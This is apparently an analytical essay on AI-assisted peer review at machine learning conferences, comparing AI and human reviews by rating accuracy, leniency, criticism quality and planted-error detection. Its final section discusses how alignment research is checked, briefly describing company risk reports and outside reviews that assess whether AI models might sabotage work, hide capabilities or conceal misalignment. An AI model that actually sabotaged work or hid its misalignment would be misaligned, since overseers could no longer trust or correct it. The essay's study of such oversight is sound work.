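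The lenient reviewer is therefore far more useful, despite matching fewer decisions. A conference could match all five decisions by subtracting three points from each of the lenient reviewer's ratings, but no such correction would help with the erratic reviewer's ratings.

### AI-assisted reviews match slightly fewer decisions

Sharma and colleagues counted how often a review's final rating at ICLR 2024 and 2025 fell on the same side of the acceptance line as the decision. Human reviews matched the decision 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted reviews 73.8%. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because always recommending rejection would have matched about 68% of the time, which is the share of reviews in the data that were of papers ICLR did not accept.

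The gap between human and AI-assisted reviews depends on the quality of the paper. Sharma and colleagues again judged quality from one human rating that they set aside. When that rating was a 3, human reviews matched the decision 80.8% of the time and AI-assisted reviews 73.5%. When it was an 8, the rates were nearly equal, at 78.8% for human reviews and 79.2% for AI-assisted ones.

Leniency towards weak papers would produce this pattern. When the set-aside rating was a 5, 91.6% of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with ICLR's decision favoured a paper it rejected. Sharma and colleagues don't give the same figure for human reviews, so it's unclear how unusual that is. They also don't report an AUC, so AI-assisted reviewers may rank papers as well as other reviewers do but recommend acceptance a little too often.

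### Fully generated reviews separate papers less well

Baumann and colleagues calculated AUCs for ICLR 2026 using ratings from before the discussion. For each paper, they separately averaged the ratings in reviews that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated and the ratings in all the paper's other reviews.

| Papers | Other reviews | Fully generated reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,015 with at least one of each | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
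| 1,850 with at least two of each | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Consistent leniency can't explain why the fully generated reviews do worse, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves the AUC unchanged.

Part of the gap in the first row comes from the number of reviews. Papers had about 3.9 reviews on average, and a typical paper in that row probably had more human reviews than fully generated ones. An average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating, whoever wrote them. The comparison is fairer in the second row, where most papers must have had two reviews of each kind, and the gap there is less than half as large.

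The remaining gap of about 0.05 is probably real, although the two rows cover different papers. People submitted the AI-written reviews in this comparison and may have chosen some of the ratings themselves.

### Ratings that come from the model

In their sample of 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human ratings, compared with 0.49 between the two AI models' ratings. They interpret this as a sign that the models agree with each other much more than with people.

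The 0.15 combines different results for two models. GPT-5.1's ratings correlated at 0.26 with those of individual human reviewers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.12. The ratings of two human reviewers of the same paper in this sample correlated at 0.14, so GPT-5.1's rating predicted a human reviewer's rating better than another human reviewer's did.

If people and models were all noisy judges of the same underlying quality, the correlation between an AI rating and a human one would be about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. GPT-5.1's correlation matches that exactly. Claude's is lower, which suggests that its ratings partly measure something that human reviewers' ratings don't. However, all of these correlations are imprecise because they are based on 60 papers.

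Other studies compared models' ratings with the average human rating of each paper:

| Who rated the papers | Papers | Rank correlation with human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, abstract only | 11,513 from ICLR 2025 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini, abstract only | 232 from ICLR 2025, spread over the whole scale | 0.42 |
| GPT-oss-120B, abstract only | the same 232 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, abstract only | the same 232 | 0.00 |
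| DeepSeek-V3.2, ten different prompts | 7,083 from ICLR 2024 | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 50 from ICLR 2026 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL | the same 50 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | the same 50 | −0.02 |
| One human, against the paper's other reviewers | ICLR 2025 | 0.45 |

The first four rows and the last are from Huang and Zhou, the DeepSeek row is from Qin and colleagues, and the rest are from Fichtl and colleagues.

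In the first two rows, GPT-4o mini's correlation doubled when Huang and Zhou picked papers from across the whole scale, because papers that are far apart are easier to rank. A result from a sample with many very good and very bad papers will therefore overstate how well a model would do on a normal set of submissions.

GPT-5's correlation of 0.60 comes from only 50 papers, so the true value could be from about 0.4 to 0.75. Even 0.4 compares well with a human reviewer. At ICLR 2026, two reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlated at 0.18 before the discussion. At that level of agreement, one reviewer's rating should correlate at only about 0.26 with the average of the paper's other reviewers, and a perfect judge's rating at about 0.67. The table's human figure of 0.45 is higher because it seems to come from final ratings, which reviewers had brought closer together during the discussion.

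### Good rankings with useless cut-offs

GPT-4o mini had some ability to rank papers, but its recommendations were useless. Huang and Zhou treated an average human rating below 6 as a rejection and applied the same cut-off to the model's ratings. The model gave almost every paper at least a 6, so it identified only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had rated below 6.

Moving the model's cut-off until it rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the human reviewers, raised its κ from 0.004 to 0.112 without changing its ranking of the papers. This was still far below the 0.341 for a single human reviewer. A κ of 0.112 corresponds to about 57% correct recommendations, slightly below the 59.5% that rejecting every paper would achieve.

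Huang and Zhou also had the model compare papers in pairs and calculated ratings from the results, as in chess. This worked less well than rating each paper separately when both methods rejected the right share of all the submissions. With the original cut-off, comparing pairs caught 66.4% of the papers below the line in the sample of 232, compared with 4.3% for separate ratings, but this was mainly because the two methods' scores fell in different parts of the scale.

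A model can match the average human score and still rank papers poorly. Qin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 past ICLR score patterns and told it to lower its first impression by about a point. Its average came within 0.05 points of the human average, but its ranking was the worst of the ten prompts tested, with a correlation of 0.32. A plainer prompt produced scores that were 1.3 points too high on average but gave the best ranking, with a correlation of 0.42.

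### Accepted, rejected and outstanding papers

Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 rated accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers rated them 1.53 points higher. GPT-5's ratings were also less spread out, so the difference in points overstates its disadvantage. If the ratings follow bell curves, the AUC is about 0.76 for GPT-5 and about 0.87 for the average human rating. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for Llama 4 and Qwen3.

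In the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepted ICLR 2026 papers significantly higher ratings than rejected ones. Unlike the human ratings, none of the three models' ratings separated orals from posters.

The models' difficulty in identifying ICLR orals is weak evidence against them, because ICLR chooses orals largely based on human ratings. At NeurIPS 2021, a second human committee also had trouble picking out the same top papers as the first. A fairer test would compare the models with human reviewers who had no part in the decision.

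There are no results yet for the models of late 2026. Guo collected ratings from twenty models in November, but nobody can check them against the ICLR 2027 decisions until ICLR announces those on 9 December.

### Human reviewers help make the decisions they are tested on

Area chairs read the submitted reviews before they decide, so a submitted rating can match the decision because it influenced it. If four reviewers rated every paper at random and the area chair accepted the 30% of papers with the highest averages, each reviewer's AUC would still be about 0.74, because each rating makes up a quarter of the average. A fifth random rating that the area chair never saw would have an AUC of 0.5.

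An AUC of 0.71 for fully generated reviews therefore does not prove that their ratings contain any information about merit. Neither does the finding that all the reviews together predict decisions better than the human ones alone. The fully generated reviews may have added useful judgements, or area chairs may simply have taken them into account. Russo Latona and colleagues' matched comparison suggests that AI-assisted reviews, too, can affect whether a paper is accepted.

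Human reviews agree more closely with acceptance decisions than AI reviews do, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that human reviews have more influence on those decisions. Reviewers could also agree with a decision without influencing it, if they judge the paper the same way as the area chair.

Final ratings make the problem worse, because reviewers change them during the discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues looked at papers with one rating well below all the others. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when the low-scoring reviewer raised the rating and 19% when the reviewer did not. The records don't make clear whether the new rating helped the paper or the reviewer gave in after it was clear the other reviewers would prevail.

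Reviewers can agree more after a discussion without judging papers better. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average ratings correlated at 0.575 before their separate discussions and 0.586 afterwards, so the discussions barely brought the committees closer. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2025 with realistic rating changes but no new information about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can add information, so the simulation doesn't show that they make decisions worse.

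Study-generated reviews avoid this circularity because area chairs never see them. But this also means that comparing their AUC directly with that of a submission's own reviewers favors the human reviewers. The human AUC of 0.87 is based on the average ratings of reviewers whose opinions the area chairs were weighing, whereas GPT-5's reviews, with an estimated AUC of 0.76, had no influence on the decisions.

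### Agreement with a decision is not the same as good judgement

Even an outsider who predicts decisions well may not be a good judge of research. Qin and colleagues trained SciBERT, a small language model from 2019, to predict the average human ratings of ICLR 2024 papers from their text. On papers it had not trained on, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the human ratings, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a far more capable model, reached 0.42 at best. This doesn't show that SciBERT understands the papers better, because it had learned which features of a text go with high ratings, and those can include fashionable topics and polished writing.

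Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers from the 2014 experiment seven years later, using citations as a measure of importance that doesn't come from the reviewers. They found that reviewers' quality scores correlated with later citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. The reviewers could identify weak papers but couldn't pick out the best.

Huang and Zhou got a more favourable result for human reviewers, using 126 of their ICLR 2025 papers. Average human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with citations, and the correlation was still above 0.4 among accepted papers and among rejected papers. GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with citations, and most of that correlation disappeared once they controlled for the human ratings.

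When GPT-4o mini rated papers in groups of five, the correlation with citations rose to 0.38, and it was still 0.30 after the same control. But on these papers, group ratings agreed less with human ratings (0.24) than separate ratings (0.29) or pairwise comparisons (0.35) did. If this result holds up, a model could be useful because it detects things that human reviewers miss, but this would lower its score on a test of agreement with decisions.

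The sample is small and includes only papers that already had at least one citation. Citation counts also depend on how popular the topic is and how well known the authors are, so they are another noisy measure of merit.

### AI-assisted metareviews accept more papers

Area chairs also write metareviews with AI help. Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted metareviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 were more favourable than human ones to papers with similar ratings. They modelled the chance p that a paper gets in as

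log(p / (1 − p)) = 3.327m − 0.288s + 0.214A + γ′Z,

where m is the paper's average rating, s is the standard deviation of its ratings, A is 1 if the metareview is AI-assisted, and Z is the research area.

The estimate of 0.214 means that an AI-assisted metareview is associated with 1.24 times the odds of acceptance. A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance would have a 55% chance, about the same effect as adding 0.06 points to its average rating. The published margin of error of ±0.01 is too small to be correct for about 19,000 papers. A realistic margin is closer to ±0.1, which still leaves the range entirely above zero.

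This doesn't show that AI makes area chairs more generous. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use AI mostly for acceptances, where summarising the reviews is enough, and write rejections themselves because those need more careful reasons. Area chairs who use AI may also be more lenient to begin with, or the word-frequency method may be more likely to flag metareviews that praise a paper.

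Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and had it write the metareviews and decide alone which papers to accept. GPT-4o accepted 44 papers (19.1%), while the area chairs accepted 107 (46.5%). All 44 were among the 107, so GPT-4o could recognise clear acceptances but turned down the other 63 papers that the area chairs accepted.

GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the real decisions, with a κ of about 0.43. A much simpler rule, accepting every paper with an average rating of at least 6, does better. Huang and Zhou found that it matched 87.8% of ICLR 2025's decisions, with a κ of 0.75.

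GPT-4o was far too generous as a reviewer and far too strict as an area chair. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it took the scale's labels literally. An 8 is officially an "accept", but people at ICLR treat it as the mark of a very good paper. A model that follows the official labels might give high ratings too easily and, as area chair, reject papers with ratings that usually get them accepted.

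Area chairs accepted 51.6% of the papers whose real metareviews were AI-assisted, while GPT-4o would have accepted 20.5%. GPT-4o matched the area chairs' decisions on 68.9% of these papers, compared with 76.9% of the papers with human metareviews. Area chairs who used AI agreed with GPT-4o no more often than the others did, although they may have used other models or asked different questions.

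## Whether the criticisms are right and useful

A review that disagrees with the conference's decision can still be the best one a paper gets, for example if it is the only one to notice a serious error. Researchers have therefore also studied which reviews readers prefer, how many criticisms are correct, whether reviewers find known errors in a paper, and what people change after getting AI feedback.

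Reviews from carefully run AI systems have matched or beaten human reviews on several of these tests, in one case reviews by well-paid experts. The studies conflict on whether AI reviews contain more mistakes.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review at the 2026 AAAI conference received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no rating or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

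The system ran OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and worked in steps:

1. Another model converted each PDF into text with readable equations and tables, because GPT-5 had misread these in early tests that used the PDF alone.
2. GPT-5 went through the paper five times, looking for a different kind of problem each time: the story (whether the evidence supports the main claims), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related work.
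3. It combined its findings into a draft review.
4. It compared the draft with the paper and listed unsupported claims and factual mistakes.
5. It wrote the final review.

A second model then screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged. Biswas and colleagues also checked 1,356 citations from 100 of the reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

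Authors, reviewers and area chairs could then answer a survey about individual reviews, rating statements about each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey got 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table leaves out the criterion where their advantage was smallest.

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
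|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points I had not considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |
| Made technical errors | +0.22 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |

On the last three rows, a positive number counts against the AI reviews.

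Biswas and colleagues pooled responses from authors and committee members, which may exaggerate the AI reviews' advantages. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and committee members supplied the rest. If authors gave every review a 0 for thoroughness and committee members gave every review a 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, although nobody preferred either kind. But when Biswas and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so pooling can't explain the whole result.

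Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI. Authors may have been more forgiving of a review that had no rating and so couldn't directly cause their paper's rejection.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most frequent complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

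### Claude Opus 4.8 against paid experts

Many human reviewers at AAAI were new because the committee had nearly tripled in a year. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with much stronger human reviews. These came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

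The study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with only the paper and the instructions that the human reviewers had followed, and once with a custom prompt and web search.

GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews of each paper without labels showing who wrote them. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI reviews written with web search won 132 of 134 pairs, and GPT-5.5's choice in the other two depended on the order. King and Worthington also compared the reviews in seven areas, including methods, framing and sources, and the AI reviews won in all seven.

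King and Worthington tested in several ways whether this one-sided result merely reflected a bias in GPT-5.5 toward AI prose. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead over human reviews of similar length and over human reviews rewritten in an AI style. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) adds that giving GPT-5.5 the full manuscript barely changed the result.

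Three former journal editors compared pairs of reviews without knowing that one in each pair came from AI, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. They had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how helpful a review seemed but not whether its criticisms were true.

A separate check compared the claims in the reviews with the manuscripts. By EconoTimes' count, claims in AI reviews were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for claims in human reviews. This check used the AI reviews written without web search or a custom prompt.

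*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects criticisms of the study: few of the papers were qualitative, a language model came up with the areas of comparison, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. These objections weaken the preference results more than they weaken the count of false claims. Erz nonetheless believes language models are excellent reviewers and uses them to check drafts.

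Earlier comparisons on journal manuscripts gave less clear results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

King and Worthington call for more evidence before applying their result outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. Reviewers at machine learning conferences are unpaid and review several papers at once, so they should be easier for AI to beat than rapidPeer's experts. But many machine learning papers depend on proofs, code and long appendices, where AI reviewers may make more mistakes.

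The rapidPeer reviews also had a different task, which was to help authors improve a draft, so the study isn't evidence about ratings or acceptance decisions. In Guo's test, Opus 4.8 rated ICLR 2027 papers more favourably than human reviewers did, so a model can write better criticisms than people do and still rate papers too generously. Turner accepts that AI can help authors improve papers but wants an accountable person to decide what gets published.

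### Judging one criticism at a time

King and Worthington found fewer false claims in AI reviews than in human ones, whereas respondents at AAAI thought the AI reviews made more technical errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 specialist scientists to judge each criticism separately. They spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals.

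The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could search the web and open the paper's supplementary files and code. They reviewed the same pre-review version of the manuscript as the journals' human reviewers.

For each criticism, a scientist first decided whether it was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least slightly significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

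| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully positive criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer was statistically significant.

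The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked. This limit may have made the test easier for the models, because a reviewer who can raise only five points has good reason to leave out the trivial ones, though Kim and colleagues consider it a stricter test. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many fully positive criticisms as GPT-5.2 (544 versus 259, counting a criticism twice when two scientists rated it).

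Specialists also sometimes disagree about whether a criticism is correct. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and disagreed about the correctness of 14.2%. Because they marked few criticisms as wrong, they would have disagreed on only about 20% by chance, which gives a κ of 0.28.

Most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of details across long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. The models would probably make the same mistakes when reviewing a machine learning paper with a 40-page appendix.

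About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. Scientists judged 82% of these correct and almost half fully positive, so an AI review can add useful points that all the human reviewers missed. Each additional AI reviewer would add less, because the criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped more (21%) than those from two human reviewers (3%).

Kim and colleagues also released their own reviewing tool, CMU Paper Reviewer. On an automated version of their test, 95.5% of its criticisms were good, compared with 59.8% for Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview. But it made the fewest criticisms, with 4.7 per paper against 11.1 and 18.6, according to CMU's page for the tool. It therefore made about 4.5 good criticisms per paper, compared with 6.6 for Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 10.7 for OpenAIReview. An author who can quickly dismiss bad criticisms might prefer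 the longest list, but an area chair with dozens of papers probably wouldn't.

### Finding planted errors

Biswas and colleagues measured how many errors AI reviewers miss, which checking the criticisms in a review doesn't show. They had GPT-5.4 plant errors in 120 papers from the previous AAAI conference, producing 783 altered versions with one error each, such as a missing baseline or a misinterpreted result. They then counted how many of these errors appeared in reviews from the full AAAI system and in reviews from a single prompt with no intermediate stages.

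| Kind of error | Planted errors | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system did better on every kind of error, but its final reviews left out some of the errors it had found. The stage that looked for problems of significance found 53% of them, while the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

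Two people checked 35 of the planted errors and agreed that a reviewer should raise 22 of them. They considered nine too minor to mention and disagreed about the other four. The results for correctness are the most trustworthy, because both people accepted six of the seven errors they checked in that category.

No human reviewers took the test, so it doesn't show whether people would have found more or less than 64%. Biswas and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms. A system that flags everything would find every planted error, and AAAI's respondents complained that the AI reviews were long and picky.

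False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a system finds most serious errors. Suppose 10 of 100 hypothetical submissions contain a serious error, and a system finds 64% of these errors but also reports a serious error in 20% of the 90 sound papers. It would raise about 6 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so an area chair who believed every alarm would be wrong about three times in four.

In a larger test, Teo and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five conferences. The model o3 judged whether a review had identified the planted contradiction. On papers without planted errors, o3 correctly answered "no" 99.9% of the time. That shows how rarely o3 credits a review with a discovery it didn't make, but not how often the reviewing systems report errors that don't exist.

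In a check on reviews that had found the planted contradiction, o3 recognised this in 86.8% of them. At that rate, a system that found 60% of the contradictions would score about 52%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Human raters looked at 50 of the contradictions and said 34% did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences.

Teo and colleagues cite two 2025 projects that tested models on real errors. The projects selected papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a clear error, then asked models to find it. Finding an error when asked to look for one is easier than noticing it while writing a full review.

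The closest measure to a false-alarm rate in these studies is the share of criticisms that judges marked as wrong. That share was 14% to 18% for the three models in Kim and colleagues' study and 5.5% for Opus 4.8 in King and Worthington's check. These figures can't be combined with the AAAI system's 64% because they come from other models and fields.

### What reviewers and authors change

In a trial at ICLR 2025 by the computer scientist James Zou and collaborators, AI commented on reviewers' drafts instead of reviewing the papers. Stanford HAI's *AI's growing role as scientific peer reviewer* describes the trial as a randomised experiment covering roughly 20,000 reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews.

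Some of the 27% would have edited their reviews anyway, so the effect of the feedback is the difference in edit rates between reviewers who got it and those who didn't. Edited reviews also aren't necessarily better. Still, using AI to give reviewers feedback is less risky than having it write the review, because the reviewer judges the paper and can ignore bad suggestions.

Before submitting a paper, authors can also get feedback on its proofs, experiments and writing from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which is built on Gemini models. ICLR (2026) offered the tool for a week in September 2026, limited each author to one paper, and did not show the comments to reviewers or area chairs.

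Authors who had used the tool at earlier conferences reported making substantial changes. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said the feedback led them to run new experiments. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful.

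An author who spends an hour repairing a proof probably had a real gap to repair, so the first figure is better evidence than general satisfaction. The new experiments are harder to interpret because some authors may have run them only to avoid a standard complaint. All of these figures come from people who chose to use the tool and answer a survey, with no comparison to feedback from colleagues. ICLR also warned that the tool could flag correct statements as errors and miss real flaws.

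In the NeurIPS 2026 experiment with volunteer reviewers, area chairs judge the quality of reviews written with and without AI help. This allows a more direct comparison and is more informative than counting edits.

### Why the same model can help or harm

GPT-5 wrote the AAAI reviews that many respondents found useful, but it did badly at recommending decisions. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-processing conference, with prompts that used the conference's reviewer guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini recommended accepting nearly every paper, and o3 and GPT-5 recommended accepting almost two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter.

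A hurried reviewer who pastes a chatbot's answer into the review form also has to enter a rating, and the easiest choice is the chatbot's. AAAI avoided this problem by not asking for ratings.

The organisers also took steps that a hurried reviewer skips. They fixed the problem with equations and tables, gave the model tools, had it check its draft, and inspected samples before finishing the run. The staged system found about 50% more of the planted errors than a single prompt did.

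When conference organisers provide an AI review, they label it, and the paper still gets its usual human reviews. If a reviewer instead pastes in an AI review as their own, it replaces a human review and appears to be a person's considered opinion, so the area chair has less reason to doubt any false criticism in it. The same mistake does little harm in private feedback to authors, because they know their paper well enough to reject most false criticisms.

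Elaborate systems may matter less with newer models. In King and Worthington's check, Opus 4.8 had only the paper and the standard instructions, and it made fewer false claims than paid experts. But it ran at its highest reasoning setting, which a reviewer using a chatbot may not choose or have access to.

There is little direct evidence on whether the criticisms in pasted reviews are right. At ICLR 2026, ratings in fully generated reviews distinguished accepted from rejected papers less well than other ratings did, and some authors complained of invented citations. None of these studies had experts check the individual criticisms in such reviews, as Kim and colleagues did for journal papers. By late 2026, some reviewers who paste in a strong model's answer may be submitting better criticisms, but a less reliable rating, than they would have written themselves in the same half hour.

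## What the differences mean for the vetting of alignment research

A company may release an AI model partly because researchers reported that a safeguard works or that they found no dangerous behaviour in a test. If the research is wrong, the consequences can reach well beyond the field. AI-written reviews could let more such errors through, but the evidence is mostly indirect, because few studies of these reviews report results for alignment papers separately.

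### Who checks alignment research

Authors who submit to ICLR choose a primary area for their paper. The area for alignment also covers fairness, safety, privacy and societal questions, so any figure for it includes papers on those topics too. Some alignment papers go to other areas, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. NeurIPS, ICML and workshops also publish alignment research. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to conferences, and they usually review papers more lightly.

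Researchers also post work on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where readers comment in public. A post can attract specialists a conference wouldn't have assigned to it, but nobody has to comment. There is no acceptance decision, so most findings about conference ratings don't apply.

Some of the most important safety claims appear in AI companies' own reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

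Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

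The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with its conclusion but rejected much of the case for it, which a single rating could not express.

METR draws similar distinctions in its other reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

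How much such a review can establish depends on what the company shares and what it lets the reviewers publish. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for its March review. METR's evaluators also saw extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the reasoning on trust.

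*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's unfavourable review of Anthropic in May shows that it does publish criticism of the company, but doesn't address the objection about authority.

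### The worry about AI-written reviews

The case for concern has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment papers receive AI-written reviews, as other papers do.
2. These reviews tend to be lenient towards weak papers and to stress standard gaps in the experiments.
3. The decisive flaws in alignment research often lie elsewhere, for example in whether a test of deception measures deception.
4. Weak safety claims therefore get through, and reviewers misjudge unusual conceptual work.

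### How many alignment papers get such reviews

Baumann and colleagues analysed the decisions on 14,174 ICLR 2026 papers. Of these, 8,108 (57%) had at least one review that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated, and 93 had only such reviews. If alignment papers are typical, more than half of them also had at least one.

That figure is an inference, and the true one could be quite different. Liang and colleagues estimated that the AI share of review text at ICLR 2024 was more than three times as high in some areas as in others. Alignment researchers might use AI more than others because they work with language models every day, or less because they are more wary of them. Pangram's labels and the papers' areas are public, so anyone could count how many reviews of alignment papers were labeled as AI-written.

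Baumann and colleagues split one result by area. In all 21 primary areas of ICLR 2026, fully AI-generated reviews of different papers were more alike than other reviews were. The alignment area therefore had such reviews too, but the difference there may have been small, because with so many pairs of reviews even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The effect ranged from almost nothing in causal reasoning to moderate in infrastructure and systems. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of fully generated reviews was more alike than a random pair of other reviews 51% of the time in causal reasoning and 62% of the time in infrastructure and systems.

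### Whether the leniency extends to alignment papers

The regression by Sharma and colleagues accounts for a paper's area only by allowing some areas to have higher ratings overall. It uses a single gap between AI-assisted and human reviews for every area, so its 0.25 points is an average across them. The gap for alignment papers could be zero or twice as large.

The closest evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who had four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) rate ICLR 2024 papers. Their sample includes 521 papers from an area they call "Societal AI Ethics", which included safety that year. Treating that area as a stand-in for alignment is another inference.

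All the models were too generous on average, so Qin and colleagues first removed each model's general leniency. They replaced each rating A with

A′ = aA + b, where a = σ(H) / σ(A) and b = μ(H) − aμ(A).

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and H stands for the human ratings. After this adjustment, a model's ratings have the same mean and standard deviation as the human ratings across all papers, so any gap that remains within one area is specific to that area.

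The models still rated the societal papers higher than people did, but all four rated learning theory papers 0.36 to 0.62 points lower. One possible reason is that the models gave relatively low ratings to papers with many formulas. Societal papers averaged 11 formulas in the main text, and learning theory papers averaged 27. But the difference associated with formulas was only 0.10 to 0.29 points, so it probably explains only part of the pattern.

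The models ranked the societal papers less well partly because the human ratings of those papers were less reliable (0.60, compared with 0.73 for papers on generative models). A model that judged both areas equally well would have a correlation about 9% lower on the societal papers for this reason alone.

Some evidence suggests that models from 2025 were more generous than usual to papers in the area that included safety. But that evidence comes from ratings generated for research, and Guo's results suggest that the newest models are often stricter than people. Nobody has published the rating gap for alignment papers in reviews that people submit with AI help.

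### An invented paper on deception

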